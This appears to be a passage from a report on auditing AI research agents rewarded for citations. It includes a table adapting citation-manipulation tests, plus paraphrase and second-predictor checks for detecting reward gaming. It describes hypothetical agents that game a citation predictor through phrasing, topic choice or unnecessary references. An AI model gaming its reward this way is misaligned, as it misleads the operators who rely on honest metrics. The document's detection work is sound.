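When agents earn credit for citations received, most of the tests are still useful with some changes.

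| Test | Does it carry over? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-citation share | Yes | Group agents by memory and operator |
| Share of citations from one source | Yes | Set limits from runs without the reward |
| Concentration in the two-year window | Not in a new archive | Leave it out until the archive is several years old |
| c²-index | With a new baseline | Allow for how few papers each agent has |
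| Overlap between reference lists | With a new baseline | Measure the overlap between agents that use the same model and search tool |
| CIDRE and other null models | With a new baseline | Estimate expected citations from search logs or runs without the reward |
| Signs of personal connection | With a new baseline | Look for shared memories, models and operators instead of co-authorship |
| Checks that references exist and support the text | Yes | Add a check for unnecessary references |

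The two-year window does not work for a new archive because every paper in it is recent. For the same reason, Clarivate exempts new journals from suppression for stacking.

If the reward is a predicted citation count, the tests that count citations received have no data to use. Checks on the agent's reference list won't reveal gaming either if the predictor reads only a title and abstract. The auditor therefore has to test the predictor itself.

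One way is to change the wording and keep the content. Alemohammad and colleagues did this to find out what their models were responding to. Several models rewrote all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini then chose from the new versions. For the four most faithful sets of rewrites, its preferences correlated with the original ones at 0.96 or higher after correction for random variation, so it was responding to what the papers were about rather than to particular phrases.

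An operator could apply the same test to a citation predictor. If it predicts 40 citations for an agent's abstract but only 22 for a faithful paraphrase, the agent probably gained much of its reward from phrasing. If paraphrasing lowers the predictions for the agent's abstracts far more than for human abstracts, the agent has probably learned in training which phrases raise the predictions.

Paraphrasing won't expose an agent that has moved to a fashionable topic, so the operator should also fix the topic in advance, as Kale and colleagues did. A second predictor, trained on different papers and never used as a reward, could be another check. If an agent's scores rise steadily on the first predictor but not on the second, the agent has probably learned the first one's errors. But the two predictors may share some errors, particularly if they come from the same base model.
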